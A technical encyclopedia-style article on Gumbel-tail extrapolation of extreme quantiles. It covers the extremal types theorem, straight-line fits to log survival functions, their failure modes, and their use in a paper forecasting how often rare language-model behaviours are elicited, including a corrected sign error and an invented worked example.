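# Gumbel-tail extrapolation: forecasting extreme quantiles from a straight line through the largest observations

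## Background: rare values, extreme quantiles and the three limiting shapes

Gumbel-tail extrapolation is a statistical method for forecasting values rarer than any in a sample. The analyst takes the largest observations, plots the logarithm of the probability of exceeding each one against its size, fits a straight line through the points by least squares, and extends the line to probabilities too low to estimate directly from the sample. Hydrologists have long used such lines to estimate flood levels, and AI researchers now use one to forecast how often a language model will misbehave over far more queries than they can test. The method belongs to extreme value theory, the branch of probability that deals with the largest and smallest members of a sample.

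The Gumbel distribution is named after Emil Julius Gumbel (1891–1966), a German mathematician and anti-Nazi writer who lost his licence to teach at Heidelberg in 1932 and continued his career in France and New York. His book *Statistics of Extremes* (1958) did much to bring the theory to floods and other physical measurements. Smith and Weissman's *Extreme Values* describes how he judged the shape of a tail by fitting a curve through a probability plot of the data.

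### Levels beyond the sample

Engineers regularly need to know about events that nobody has recorded. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, gives the example of a sea wall that has to hold for 100 years when the local gauge has run for only ten. A sample of m observations shows fairly well how often the sea passes a moderate level, but it provides no direct evidence about a level passed less often than once in m observations. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, make the general point that there is no information in regions without data, so any guarantee about those regions needs an additional assumption. Coles concedes that such extrapolation takes a leap of faith, but argues that applications require it and that a method with some mathematical rationale is better than one with none.

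Suppose a harbour gauge has recorded the peak water levels of 20 separate storms a year for 50 years, giving m = 1,000 peaks. The *order statistics* of this sample are the peaks sorted by size, and the *top k* are the k largest. The *survival function* S(x) is the probability that a random value, here the peak of a random storm, exceeds x. If 20 of the 1,000 peaks are above 3.0 metres, the natural estimate of S(3.0) is 20/1,000, or 0.02.

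The quantile Q(n) is the level that a random value exceeds with probability 1/n, so S(Q(n)) = 1/n. In the harbour, Q(50) is about 3.0 metres. Q(n) is an *extreme quantile* when 1/n is too small to estimate directly from the sample, which here means n above about 1,000.

Engineers usually restate such a level in years. With 20 storms a year, the chance that a storm exceeds a 1-in-100,000-storm level in any given year is about 20/100,000, or 1 in 5,000. The level's *return period* is then 5,000 years, and the level is called the 5,000-year return level. The return period expresses a yearly probability rather than a timetable. Smith and Weissman define the N-year value as the event that occurs in any one year with probability 1/N. Coles adds that the figure has meaning only while the conditions behind the record stay the same.

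The *extrapolation factor* measures how far beyond the data a forecast reaches. It is the probability at the edge of the data divided by the probability being forecast. The highest of the 1,000 peaks corresponds to a probability of about 1/1,000, so a forecast of Q(100,000) has an extrapolation factor of 100.

### The extremal types theorem

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent values has a nearly normal distribution once we subtract its mean and divide by a suitable scale, almost regardless of the distribution the values came from. The extremal types theorem is the counterpart for the largest value. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett stated it in 1928 without a rigorous proof, which Boris Gnedenko supplied in 1943.

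Let Mₙ be the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. Mₙ stays at or below x only if every single draw does, so

Pr(Mₙ ≤ x) = (1 − S(x))ⁿ.

For any x that the distribution can exceed, this probability shrinks to zero as n grows. The maximum just keeps moving towards the upper end of the range. To find a stable shape one has to move along with it, subtracting a number bₙ and dividing by a positive number aₙ, both of which depend on n. Suppose that for some choice of these numbers

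Pr((Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ x) → G(x) as n → ∞,

where G is a genuine spread of values and not a single point. Then, apart from a shift and a change of scale, G must be a member of the *generalized extreme value distribution*:

G(x) = exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)), for all x with 1 + γx > 0.

The number γ (gamma) is the *shape parameter*. When γ is zero the formula takes its limiting form, which is the *Gumbel distribution*:

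G(x) = exp(−e^(−x)),

or, with a location μ and a scale β written in, exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)). As Coles stresses, no other limits are possible, whatever the original distribution was.

The exponential distribution, with S(x) = e^(−x/β), illustrates one of these limits. If bₙ = β log n and aₙ = β, using natural logarithms, the probability that the maximum stays below bₙ + aₙx is (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ. This tends to exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution, as n grows. Under this limit, with β = 1 and n = 1,000, the largest value has a 50% chance of exceeding 7.3 and a 5% chance of exceeding 9.9. Multiplying n by e (about 2.72) shifts the distribution of the maximum up by β without changing its shape. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) gives the corresponding limits for Pareto, uniform and normal samples.

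### Three domains of attraction

The *domain of attraction* of a limit is the set of distributions whose maxima, suitably shifted and rescaled, converge to that limit. The sign of γ divides these distributions into three groups, each with a traditional name.

| Shape parameter | Limit | Behaviour of the tail | Familiar members |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ > 0 | Fréchet | S(x) falls like a power of x; no upper limit | Pareto, Student's t |
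| γ = 0 | Gumbel | S(x) falls faster than any power of x; usually no upper limit | exponential, normal, lognormal, gamma |
| γ < 0 | Weibull | S(x) reaches zero at a finite upper limit | uniform, beta |

The Pareto distribution, a common model for wealth and insurance losses, has S(x) = x^(−α) for x above 1. Doubling the level always divides the survival probability by the same factor, 2^α, however high the level already is. Tails like this are called heavy, and *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) gives the Pareto as its example of the Fréchet domain, with γ = 1/α. In an exponential tail it is a fixed addition, not a doubling, that divides the survival probability by a constant factor. Very large values are therefore much rarer. The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 simply stops at 1, and its shape parameter is −1. (The Weibull limit is the mirror image of the Weibull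 distribution that engineers use for the strength of materials, where the weakest element matters and not the strongest.)

The Gumbel domain, which contains the distributions whose maxima tend to the Gumbel distribution, is the most varied of the three. It includes the normal distribution, whose tail falls faster than an exponential one, and the lognormal (the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal), whose tail falls more slowly. It also includes the gamma distribution, a common model for waiting times and rainfall amounts. Smith and Weissman construct a member with a finite upper limit, so a shape parameter of zero does not imply that values are unbounded.

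A distribution may also lie in no domain. The analogy with the central limit theorem is looser here, because the extreme-value theorem restricts what the limit can be but does not guarantee that one exists. Smith and Weissman give the example S(x) = 1/log x, a tail that falls too slowly for any shifting and rescaling to produce a limit. They also cite distributions of counts, such as the Poisson and the geometric, which are too lumpy to converge to a smooth limit. Such cases are unusual for measurements on a continuous scale. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, writes that all common continuous distributions satisfy the condition his method needs, which amounts to membership of one of the three domains.

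### Block maxima and threshold excesses

There are two standard ways to apply this theory to a record. The older one, *block maxima*, follows the theorem literally. The analyst divides the record into equal blocks, usually years, keeps only the highest value in each, and fits a generalized extreme value distribution to those maxima. For example, one dataset in Coles gives the highest sea level at Port Pirie, South Australia, for each year from 1923 to 1987. Early users first picked one of the three families and then estimated its location and scale. Most later users also estimate γ, so that the result reflects the uncertainty about the type of tail.

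Using only block maxima wastes data when the full record is available. In the harbour example, the analyst would keep 50 peaks and drop 950, including the second-highest peak of a rough year, which may well have been higher than the highest peak of a calm year. Analysts turned to an alternative in the early 1970s, according to Belzile and Davison's *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (2026). In this approach, the analyst sets a high *threshold* u, keeps every observation above it, and studies the *excesses*, the amounts by which those observations exceed u.

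The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem gives the form of these excesses. If a distribution lies in one of the three domains of attraction, then as u rises towards the upper end of the distribution's range, the excesses tend, after rescaling, to a *generalized Pareto distribution*. For a high threshold this means that, for y > 0,

Pr(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ),

with a scale σ that generally depends on u. (When γ is negative, the formula applies up to y = −σ/γ, and the probability is zero beyond that.) When γ is zero the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential distribution. Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan published their version in 1974, for shape parameters of zero and above. James Pickands followed in 1975 with the general result, including the converse: excesses settle into this form only if the maxima have a limit too. The γ in this formula is the same γ as in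 the limit for maxima, so the two approaches describe one tail with one shape.

Using all values above a threshold brings more of the extreme data into the fit than using block maxima, though *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels* (2026) notes that neither approach is uniformly preferable. The analyst must also choose the threshold or the block length. A very high threshold leaves few excesses and an uncertain estimate, while a low one includes ordinary values to which the theorem does not apply. Block length involves the same trade-off, with long blocks acting like high thresholds and short blocks like low ones.

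Turning the generalized Pareto formula around gives the quantile:

Q(n) ≈ u + (σ/γ)((n·S(u))^γ − 1),

or, when γ is zero,

Q(n) ≈ u + σ log(n·S(u)).

The product n·S(u) is the probability of exceeding the threshold u divided by the probability being forecast. It equals the extrapolation factor if the threshold is at the upper edge of the data. In practice the threshold is lower, so the product is larger.

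Coles works through an example using 48 years of daily rainfall records. Of 17,531 days, 152 had more than 30 millimetres of rain, so S(30) is about 0.0087. The fit gives γ = 0.18 and σ = 7.4 millimetres. For a return period of 100 years, n is 36,500 days, and the formula gives 106 millimetres, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 82 to 186. The extrapolation factor here is only about two.

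The harbour has a longer way to go, and there the shape parameter matters much more. Take the threshold of 3.0 metres, with S(3.0) = 0.02, and suppose that σ is 0.3 metres. The formula then gives these levels, in metres, for three values of γ:

| Level | Return period | γ = −0.2 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(1,000), the edge of the data | 50 years | 3.68 | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| Q(10,000) | 500 years | 3.98 | 4.59 | 5.83 |
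| Q(100,000) | 5,000 years | 4.17 | 5.28 | 8.36 |

The three shapes differ by about half a metre at the edge of the data and by more than four metres at an extrapolation factor of 100. With γ = 0, each tenfold increase in n adds the same 0.69 metres, while with γ = 0.2 each adds more than the one before. With γ = −0.2, the water can never pass 4.5 metres.

That constant step belongs to the case on which Gumbel-tail extrapolation relies. The analyst sets γ to zero, and taking logarithms of the survival function above the threshold then gives

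log S(x) ≈ log S(u) − (x − u)/β,

which is the equation of a straight line in x. Here β, the *tail scale*, takes the place of σ. It is minus one divided by the slope of the line, and also the amount by which Q(n) rises each time n is multiplied by e. When γ is zero the scale no longer depends on the threshold, so a single slope serves for the whole tail. A distribution for which the equation holds exactly above some level has an *exponential tail*. For the other members of the Gumbel domain it is an approximation, and the line is only nearly straight.

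## Why the log survival function is nearly straight, and over what range

The error in the straight-line approximation is small and easy to calculate for the Gumbel distribution itself, but for other distributions in the Gumbel domain of attraction the line is accurate only near the level at which the analyst draws it.

### From the exponential to the rest of the Gumbel domain

For the exponential distribution log S(x) is exactly −x/β, so two points on the line fix every quantile, however rare.

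The Gumbel distribution has S(x) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε stands for e^(−(x − μ)/β). Far out in the tail ε is small, and expanding the logarithm gives

log S(x) = log(1 − e^(−ε)) = log ε − ε/2 + ε²/24 − …

The leading term, log ε = −(x − μ)/β, is a straight line in x, and the log survival function lies below it by about ε/2. Since ε is nearly equal to S(x), the gap is about 0.05 at the level that one value in ten exceeds. At the level that one in 100 exceeds, it is about 0.005, too small to see on a plot.

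Other members of the Gumbel domain can look quite unlike either of these. What they share is a condition on the survival function, which is equivalent to membership. There must be a positive function s(u) such that, for every fixed x,

S(u + x·s(u)) / S(u) → e^(−x)

as u rises towards the upper end of the range. The left-hand side is the probability that a value already above u exceeds it by more than x steps of size s(u). The condition is thus the threshold theorem with a shape parameter of zero. Taking logarithms, and writing y for the distance x·s(u), gives

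log S(u + y) ≈ log S(u) − y/s(u),

which is a line of slope −1/s(u). For the smooth distributions in this section, s(u) can be S(u) divided by the density at u, and −1/s(u) is then exactly the slope of the log survival function at u.

This result is local in two ways. The condition holds x fixed while u rises, so it compares probabilities that differ by a fixed factor, e^x. The tail scale s(u) can also drift. As u rises, one step of size s(u) changes the scale by an ever smaller fraction, but over many steps the changes can add up without limit. For the normal distribution, s(u) is close to 1/u and shrinks towards zero, while for the lognormal it keeps growing. Both log survival functions are nearly straight near any high threshold, but the slope depends on the threshold.

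### The line on five known distributions

Standard distributions have known quantiles, so we can test the line on them without sampling error. The line passes through the true values of Q(100) and Q(1,000), where the survival probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, and extends to Q(100,000), where the probability is 0.00001. If the data reach only to a survival probability of 0.001, the extrapolation factor is 100. On the line, each tenfold increase in n adds the same amount to Q(n), so the forecast is Q(1,000) plus twice the difference between Q(1,000) and Q(100).

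| Distribution | Q(100) | Q(1,000) | Forecast of Q(100,000) | True Q(100,000) | How often values exceed the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 1 | 4.61 | 6.91 | 11.51 | 11.51 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Standard normal | 2.33 | 3.09 | 4.62 | 4.26 | 1 in 520,000 |
| Lognormal | 10.2 | 22.0 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 10.0 | 31.6 | 74.9 | 316 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.017 | just under 1 | never |

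The Pareto and uniform distributions lie outside the Gumbel domain of attraction, so we would not expect a straight line to fit their tails. The Pareto forecast is less than a quarter of the true value. The uniform forecast is within 2 per cent of the true value but lies above the distribution's upper limit.

The normal and lognormal distributions are both in the Gumbel domain of attraction. The normal's tail scale shrinks further into the tail, so its log survival function bends downwards and the straight-line forecast is 8 per cent too high. The lognormal's tail scale grows, so its log survival function flattens and the forecast is 36 per cent too low. A design based on the lognormal forecast would see that level exceeded nearly seven times as often as planned. Knowing that the shape parameter is zero is therefore not enough to tell whether the forecast will be too high or too low.

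Members of the domain with a finite upper limit can produce impossible forecasts, just as the uniform does. For example, if S(x) = exp(−x/(1 − x)) for x between 0 and 1, the line through the quantiles at 0.01 and 0.001 passes the upper limit of 1 at a probability of about 1 in 270,000. An analyst who suspects such a limit can try to estimate it directly. *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain* (2013) proposes an estimator for this case that is always above the largest observation.

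Domain membership guarantees that the error shrinks if the analyst starts further out and keeps the extrapolation factor the same. For the normal distribution, a line drawn through the quantiles at one in a million and one in ten million, and again extended by a factor of 100, overshoots by only 1.6 per cent. The lognormal improves more slowly, from 36 per cent too low to 23 per cent too low. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, prove more generally that the error vanishes in the tail, for both probabilities and quantiles, when the tail has no upper limit and a shape parameter of zero or more. Working out how far the extrapolation can go requires a further assumption, a second-order condition on how fast the tail approaches its limit.

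### Curvature and the penultimate approximation

It is easier to see the size of the error by turning the plot round. Write q(y) for the quantile Q(n) when log n = y. For an exponential tail q is a straight line in y, and in general its slope at any point is the tail scale s(u) at that level. A straight-line forecast follows the tangent to this curve. As Albert, Dutfoy and Girard (2020), in *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error*, observe, the error is then the remainder of a first-order Taylor expansion. If L is the logarithm of the extrapolation factor, the true quantile differs from the tangent by roughly

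½ L² · s(u) · s′(u),

where s′(u) is the rate at which the tail scale changes as the level rises. The error grows with the square of L. A factor of 10,000 therefore produces about four times the error of a factor of 100, for as long as the curvature stays about the same.

s′(u) acts as a local shape parameter. A generalized Pareto tail with scale σ and shape γ rises above its threshold by (σ/γ)(e^(γL) − 1), which expands to σ(L + γL²/2 + …). Setting σ = s(u) and γ = s′(u) matches both the slope and the curvature of the true curve. This *penultimate approximation* replaces the limiting shape of zero with the tail's small non-zero shape at u. Fisher and Tippett used the idea in 1928, when they found that a limiting distribution with a finite upper end fit normal maxima better than the Gumbel distribution did.

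For the normal distribution, the local shape is −0.13 at a survival probability of 0.01, −0.08 at 0.001 and −0.05 at 0.00001. For the lognormal, it is 0.25, 0.21 and 0.18 at the same points. Both sequences tend to zero, as the Gumbel domain requires, but very slowly. An analyst with a large sample of lognormal values could therefore correctly find a positive shape parameter at every threshold the sample can support. Such an estimate describes the tail near the data but does not establish which domain the distribution belongs to.

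### Targets far beyond the sample

In practice, the target is usually set regardless of how much data is available. For example, a government decides how rare a flood the dikes must withstand, then has to work with whatever record exists. Cees de Valk has studied what the theory can guarantee in that situation.

De Valk (2015), in *Approximation and estimation of very small probabilities of multivariate extreme events*, points out that domain membership alone gives a limit relating only probabilities within a fixed factor of each other. The limit therefore applies only to target probabilities within a fixed multiple of k/m, where m is the sample size and k, the number of top observations used, grows with m. The sample contains many exceedances at those levels, so counting them gives an unbiased estimate, and tail theory can at best make that estimate less variable. To extrapolate beyond the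 data, analysts have had to assume something about how fast the tail approaches its limit.

The targets that concern de Valk are as rare as a power of 1/m, that is, probabilities of m^(−τ) with τ above 1. For a sample of 1,000, τ = 2 means one in a million. De Valk (2016), in *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles*, starts from a level that values exceed with probability 1/t and extrapolates to a probability of t^(−λ). He measures the error as a share of the true rise between the two levels. With a shape parameter of zero, suppose that this relative error vanishes as t grows, for every λ above 1. He proves that the quantile function must then satisfy

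(q(λy) − q(y)) / g(y) → λ − 1

for some positive function g. In other words, the quantile must be close to a straight line in log n even over stretches in which log n doubles or triples. Domain membership requires straightness only over stretches of fixed length.

The normal distribution fails this test. Its quantile q(y) grows like √(2y), so the tangent at y, extended to 2y, gives 1.5 × √(2y), while the true value is 1.414 × √(2y). The line overestimates the quantile by 6 per cent and its increase from y to 2y by 21 per cent. These figures are limits for large y, so a larger sample does not remove the error if the target moves further into the tail with it.

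Stronger assumptions about convergence do not make the relative error vanish for the normal distribution either, because any assumption strong enough to do so excludes the normal. De Valk gives the seemingly mild example of assuming that the error in the domain condition shrinks faster than 1/log t, which already forces the quantile to be straight over the longer stretches. The usual assumptions also exclude the lognormal and every power of an exponential variable except the first. In the 1980s Smith and Weissman studied a related question, how the error of a fitted power-law tail behaves as level and sample size grow together. They presented their conditions as a "warning against the automatic extrapolation of estimates based on extreme-value approximations".

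De Valk's alternative is the *log-generalized Weibull* tail, or log-GW tail. It applies a regularity condition to the logarithm of the quantile and leaves the form of the curve open:

(log q(λy) − log q(y)) / g(y) → (λ^θ − 1)/θ,

with log λ on the right when θ is zero. The index θ is a number to estimate from the data, as γ is in the classical theory. It equals 0 for the exponential and the normal, 1/2 for the lognormal and 1 for every Pareto-type tail. Where the classical theory with γ = 0 offers one limiting tail, the exponential, this family offers a continuum of them. To forecast, the analyst multiplies the quantile at the starting level by exp(g(y)·(λ^θ − 1)/θ), where λ is the log of the target probability divided by the log of the starting one.

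The next table compares the approximations on the two awkward distributions in the Gumbel domain. Each approximation starts from the true quantile and the true slope at a probability of 0.001, and the log-GW column uses the true value of θ.

| Distribution and target probability | True quantile | Straight line | Penultimate | Log-GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 4.46 | 4.23 | 4.34 |
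| Normal, 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 7.19 | 5.54 | 6.41 |
| Lognormal, 1 in 100,000 | 71.2 | 52.0 | 73.3 | 72.5 |
| Lognormal, 1 in a billion | 403 | 112 | 582 | 443 |

At an extrapolation factor of 100, the penultimate and log-GW forecasts are both within about 3 per cent of the true quantile. At a factor of a million, the penultimate approximation errs in the opposite direction to the straight line because it holds the local shape constant, although it actually shrinks towards zero. It puts the lognormal quantile 45 per cent too high. The log-GW forecast stays within about 10 per cent for both distributions.

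De Valk's simulations show the same pattern with estimated parameters. He drew 1,000 samples at each of twelve sizes, from 32 to 65,536, and estimated the quantile at a probability of m^(−2) using either a generalized Pareto tail with a free shape parameter or a log-GW tail. For each estimator, he used the number of top observations that worked best in hindsight. The generalized Pareto estimates of the log quantile settled at a fixed distance above the true value for lognormal data and were too low for normal data. The bias of the log-GW estimates disappeared quickly for lognormal data and slowly for normal data. On two heavy-tailed distributions the methods performed about equally well, although the log-GW estimates, which used only three order statistics, varied more in small samples.

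The log-GW limit has a wider reach, but it controls only the logarithm of a probability, not the probability itself. If a forecast for a 1 in 100,000 event is off by 10 per cent on the log scale, the forecast frequency is off by a factor of about three. The family also excludes tails with a negative classical shape parameter. Later work has concentrated on better estimators. *A high quantile estimator based on the log-generalized Weibull tail limit* reports substantially less bias and better precision than earlier methods, and *An extreme quantile estimator for the log-generalized Weibull-tail model* provides another estimator, tested on simulated and real data.

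### Three parts of the Gumbel domain

Albert, Dutfoy and Girard approached the same problem from engineering. Dutfoy worked at Électricité de France, which uses extreme value theory to decide what floods, storms and droughts its installations must withstand, often at return periods of 100 or 1,000 years. They studied the estimator that sets the shape parameter to zero, which they call the exponential-tail estimator, and asked for which distributions its relative error vanishes. Their answer divides the Gumbel domain into three parts.

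Their 2017 paper, *Etude de l'erreur relative d'approximation des quantiles extrêmes*, states the conditions. They depend on the limit ℓ of y·q′(y)/q(y), which is the percentage by which the quantile rises when log n rises by 1 per cent. As before, the line starts at a probability of 1/t, where t is the block length in their block-maxima setting, and the target probability is t^(−τ).

| Limit ℓ | Examples | Targets for which the relative error vanishes |
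|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | exponential, gamma, logistic (ℓ = 1); S(x) = exp(−e^x) (ℓ = 0) | any fixed power of 1/t |
| any other finite value | normal (ℓ = 1/2); Weibull with shape other than 1 | τ must tend to 1 |
| infinite | lognormal | τ must tend to 1, and fast enough |

For the gamma, logistic, normal and Weibull distributions, ℓ is the Weibull tail-coefficient. El Methni and Girard list these coefficients in *A refined extreme quantile estimator for Weibull tail-distributions*. For a Weibull distribution, the coefficient is one divided by the shape parameter.

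The line works well for the gamma distribution. With a gamma shape of 4, the line through the quantiles at 0.01 and 0.001 forecasts 19.1 for Q(100,000), and the true value is 18.7. For distributions in the middle row, the error settles at a fixed share of the true quantile, 1 − (1 + ℓ(τ − 1))/τ^ℓ. At τ = 2, this gives the normal's 6 per cent overshoot and a forecast 25 per cent too low for S(x) = exp(−√x), where ℓ is 2.

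The lognormal is the most restrictive of these examples. Its forecasts become accurate only if the logarithm of the extrapolation factor is small compared with the square root of log t. That square root corresponds to a factor of 14 at t = 1,000 and 41 at t = 1,000,000, so a thousandfold increase in data only about triples the factor.

The classification is less strict than de Valk's condition because it measures the line's error relative to the whole quantile, while de Valk's condition measures it relative to the rise. For example, the tail S(x) = exp(−e^x) has quantile log y. When y doubles, the line rises by 1 and the true quantile rises by 0.69. The gap of 0.31 becomes negligible relative to log y as y grows, so the distribution belongs in the top row, but the gap is always 44 per cent of the true rise. De Valk's measure is safer for quantities with an arbitrary zero, such as water levels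 or temperatures in Celsius, because adding a constant to every value changes the error relative to the quantile without changing the forecast in any real way.

The same group also tried to make the theory usable on real records, where ℓ is unknown. *Extrapolation limits of extreme-value methods for return-levels estimation* uses the largest observations to estimate the extrapolation error, and then how far an analyst can extrapolate without exceeding a given error. For flows of the river Rhône, the method showed that extrapolation was "greatly limited". Another remedy is to change the model. Girard (2026), in *Contributions to extreme-value analysis*, describes his estimators for Weibull-type tails as an improvement on the exponential-tail method. El Methni and Girard add that these estimators converge only at a logarithmic rate, whereas the corresponding estimators for heavy tails converge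 like a power of the sample size.

### The choice of measurement scale

Whether the log survival function is straight can depend on the scale used to measure the variable. Wind pressure, for example, is proportional to the square of wind speed, so if the log survival function of pressure is exactly straight, that of speed is curved, even though both describe the same gusts. The quantiles still correspond, since the 1-in-1,000 pressure is the pressure at the 1-in-1,000 speed, but a straight line between quantiles on one scale becomes a curve on the other.

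Taking logarithms turns a Pareto variable into an exponential one. A line fitted to the logarithms of the Pareto quantiles in the first table would have forecast the correct value, 316, instead of 74.9. Weissman's estimator, the standard method for heavy tails, uses this idea. Albert and his co-authors find that it can have a smaller error than the exponential-tail estimator on some parts of the Gumbel domain.

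Taking the logarithm overcorrects for the lognormal. The logarithm of a lognormal variable is normal, so the line overshoots on the new scale. The forecast of Q(100,000) is 101 when converted back, compared with 45.5 on the original scale and a true value of 71.2. Squaring the logarithm bends the curve back and gives 68.2. Squaring also works for the normal itself, because the square of a normal variable has a gamma distribution. The forecast becomes 4.22, and the true value is 4.26.

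Every continuous distribution has a scale on which its log survival function is exactly straight. Replacing each value x with −log S(x) gives an exponential distribution. Analysts can't use this transformation because S in the far tail is what they are trying to estimate. But its existence means that a fitted line always rests on a claim about a particular scale, and that evidence for straightness on one scale is not evidence for straightness on another.

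The choice of scale matters in the language-model application. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that one sampled answer to a fixed query shows a given behaviour. They fit the line to the elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p). Unlike a probability, the score has no upper limit, and any forecast of it converts back to a valid probability. If elicitation probabilities were spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the score would have exactly a Gumbel distribution, and the log survival function for the uniform case, which failed in the first table, would be almost perfectly straight.

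The result depends on the distribution of p. Jones and colleagues compare their method with a baseline in which −log p is lognormal, which makes the score normal. If this baseline were correct, the score would still belong to the Gumbel domain, but the straight line would forecast scores that are too high.

### Whether Gumbel maxima are enough

Jones and colleagues give a general argument for the straight line in appendix B.2 of their paper. They start from the expansion given above for the Gumbel distribution, which is correct, and then extend the result to any distribution whose maximum tends to a Gumbel. If the maximum of N draws is roughly Gumbel, then the maximum of j·N draws is the maximum of j such maxima. They conclude that the original distribution inherits the Gumbel's survival function and therefore its straight tail.

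The regrouping of draws is valid, and it does establish a line. If the maximum of N draws is close to a Gumbel distribution with location μ_N and scale β_N, then (1 − S(x))^N is close to exp(−e^(−(x − μ_N)/β_N)). For levels around μ_N this gives

log S(x) ≈ −log N − (x − μ_N)/β_N,

a line of slope −1/β_N. It is the local result again, with groups of N draws in place of a threshold.

The argument does not show that the same line continues to much rarer levels, because the location and scale depend on the group size N. For normal scores, the scale is about 0.38 at N = 100 and 0.22 at N = 100,000. The maximum is approximately Gumbel in both cases, but the slopes differ by a factor of nearly 1.7. Jones and colleagues write the tail as log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with constants a and b, for all sufficiently large ψ. An exponential tail has this form, but a normal tail does not, because its slope keeps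 getting steeper.

The order of the limits is also a problem. Convergence to the Gumbel distribution means that the difference between the true probability and the Gumbel approximation becomes small. If the approximation is accurate to within 0.01 for some N, then at a level where it gives the maximum a 0.001 probability of being higher, the true probability could be ten times larger, or zero. Forecasting the maximum of 1,000 groups requires the probabilities at such levels. The theorem covers a fixed number of groups j, for which the problem disappears as N grows, but a forecaster has a fixed evaluation set and wants j to be large.

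Jones and colleagues concede that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. That caveat is needed even when the scores lie in the Gumbel domain and the fitted line has no sampling error. The direction in which the tail scale drifts also matters for safety, because the forecast overstates the risk if the scale shrinks, as the normal's does, and understates it if the scale grows, as the lognormal's does.

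Appendix B.1 gives a different, more direct argument, based on an analogy with the scaling laws of language-model training, in which the logarithm of the average loss changes linearly with the logarithm of the computing power or data used. The argument is that searching through n queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so the highest score might rise linearly with log n. If that relationship held from evaluation to deployment, it would supply the constant slope that Gumbel maxima alone do not guarantee. But the appendix presents it only as a possibility. For language models, as for floods, only data can show whether the slope stays constant over the range of the forecast.

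## Fitting the line to the largest observations

An analyst can fit the line and extend it with a spreadsheet. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Sort the m observations and keep the top k, written x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ x_k.
2. Give each of them a *plotting position*, an estimate of the probability that a random value exceeds it. The simplest choice for the i-th largest is i/m.
3. Take yᵢ, the logarithm of the i-th plotting position, and fit log S(x) = ax + b by ordinary least squares, which picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared errors in log S as small as possible.
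4. Set S equal to 1/n and solve for x.

With x̄ and ȳ for the averages over the top k, step 3 gives

a = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², b = ȳ − a·x̄,

and step 4 gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The slope a is negative, and the tail scale β is −1/a.

Jones and colleagues apply this procedure to the ten highest elicitation scores in an evaluation set. Their equation 5, −(log n − b)/a, has the wrong sign in front of b, although the preceding line of their derivation leads to the formula above. Anyone who uses the equation as printed will get forecasts that are far too high.

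### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries on a language model and estimates the elicitation probability of each. The ten highest elicitation scores are −0.60, −0.95, −1.05, −1.22, −1.30, −1.38, −1.50, −1.54, −1.58 and −1.64. A score ψ corresponds to the probability p = exp(−e^(−ψ)), so the model produces the behaviour in 16 per cent of answers to the worst query and 0.6 per cent of answers to the tenth-worst.

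The plotting positions run from 0.001 to 0.01. The average score is −1.276 and the average of log S is −5.397. Least squares gives a = −2.22 and b = −8.23, which makes the tail scale 0.45. The forecasts follow:

| n | Score Q(n) | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the edge of the data) | −0.60 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 1.48 | 0.80 |

Each tenfold increase in n adds 1.04 to the score, so −log p follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to n^(−0.45). The developer has seen no query that elicits the behaviour more than 16 per cent of the time, but extrapolating the line gives a forecast that one query in 100,000 will elicit it at least 80 per cent of the time. With the misprinted sign, the forecast score would have been 8.9, which corresponds to practically certain elicitation.

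### Why the regression's own error is wrong

Standard regression software also reports a standard error for the slope. In the example it is 0.058, or 2.6 per cent of the slope, and the line accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variance in log S. Both figures are misleading. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the points deviate from the line independently, but order statistics are dependent on one another.

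A line can fit the largest observations closely and still have quite the wrong slope, because the points do not deviate from the true line independently. In an exponential tail, the gap between the i-th and (i + 1)-th largest values is an exponential variable with mean β/i, independent of the other gaps (Tiago de Oliveira, 2017, *Statistical Analysis With Partial Information*). Each value in the top k is the k-th largest plus all the gaps in between, so an unusually wide gap between the ninth and tenth values raises all nine values above it together. The points therefore drift away from the true line in a smooth path, which a fitted line can follow closely.

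Economists use the same regression to estimate the exponent of a Pareto distribution from data such as city sizes, and Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *Rank-1/2*, worked out the correct standard error for it. The logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential tail, so their results apply here too. For large k, the standard error of the slope is √(2/k) times the slope. They report that Kratz and Resnick (1996), in *The Q-Q estimator and heavy tails*, had found the same relative error with the two variables exchanged. In simulations with k = 50, ordinary regression software gave an average standard error of 0.024, while the slope's true standard deviation was 0.185, nearly eight times as large.

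At k = 10 the formula gives a standard error of 45 per cent of the tail scale. In the example, one standard error either way moves the tail scale from 0.45 to 0.25 or 0.65. If the line still passes through the centre of the ten points, the forecast for one query in 100,000 ranges from 0.46 to 0.94. The true value would often lie outside this one-standard-error range, even if the tail were exactly exponential. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts from ten scores are sensitive to the particular evaluation set, and leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

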